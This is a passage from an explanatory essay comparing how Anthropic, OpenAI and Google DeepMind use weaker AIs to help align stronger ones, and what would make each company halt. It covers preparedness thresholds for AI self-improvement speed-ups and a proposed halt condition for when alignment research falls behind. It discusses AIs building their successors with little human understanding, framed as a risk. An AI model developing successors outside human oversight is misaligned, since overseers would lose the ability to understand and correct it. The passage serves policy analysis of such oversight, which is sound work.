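The three leading developers rely on bootstrapping to different degrees, and their conditions for stopping mostly concern something else.

Anthropic has the most direct evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, and it is putting more staff on alignment. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what finding would convince him. He also thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AIs build their successors, and those successors build theirs, without human intervention and understanding. Greenblatt's version of deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, comes close to what Amodei warns against, even though people could still shut the AIs down. A developer that heeded the warning would have to keep people involved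 and accept that alignment research can go only as fast as they can follow.

OpenAI, which plans to build an automated AI researcher, relies on the idea at least as heavily. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, explicitly required it to halt further development if AI could improve itself without people, or if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 for several months running. The halt would last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, which would be reached much earlier. On Cotra's reasoning, by the time of a fivefold speed-up researchers would have had far more than ten times their normal labour, and would have spent most of it on capabilities unless somebody had decided otherwise.

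Google DeepMind is the most reserved of the three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its 2025 research plan, relies heavily on AIs helping people oversee other AIs. It accepts that AI may have to take over more safety work if progress accelerates, because people would have little time to notice new problems. The plan can be adapted for building an automated safety researcher, but it isn't mainly about that. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such a review can hold back a particular model while the rest of the research continues.

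All of these conditions depend on how capable the AI is or how fast it is improving, and none is triggered by alignment research falling behind, which is the failure that would ruin bootstrapping. A company could fairly easily add such a condition by publishing the share of its research chips and agent hours that goes to alignment. It could then commit to holding back the next training run if that share fell below a stated level, or if its alignment team could no longer explain why current methods should work on the next model. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, who could check the figures, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had nobody in that position.
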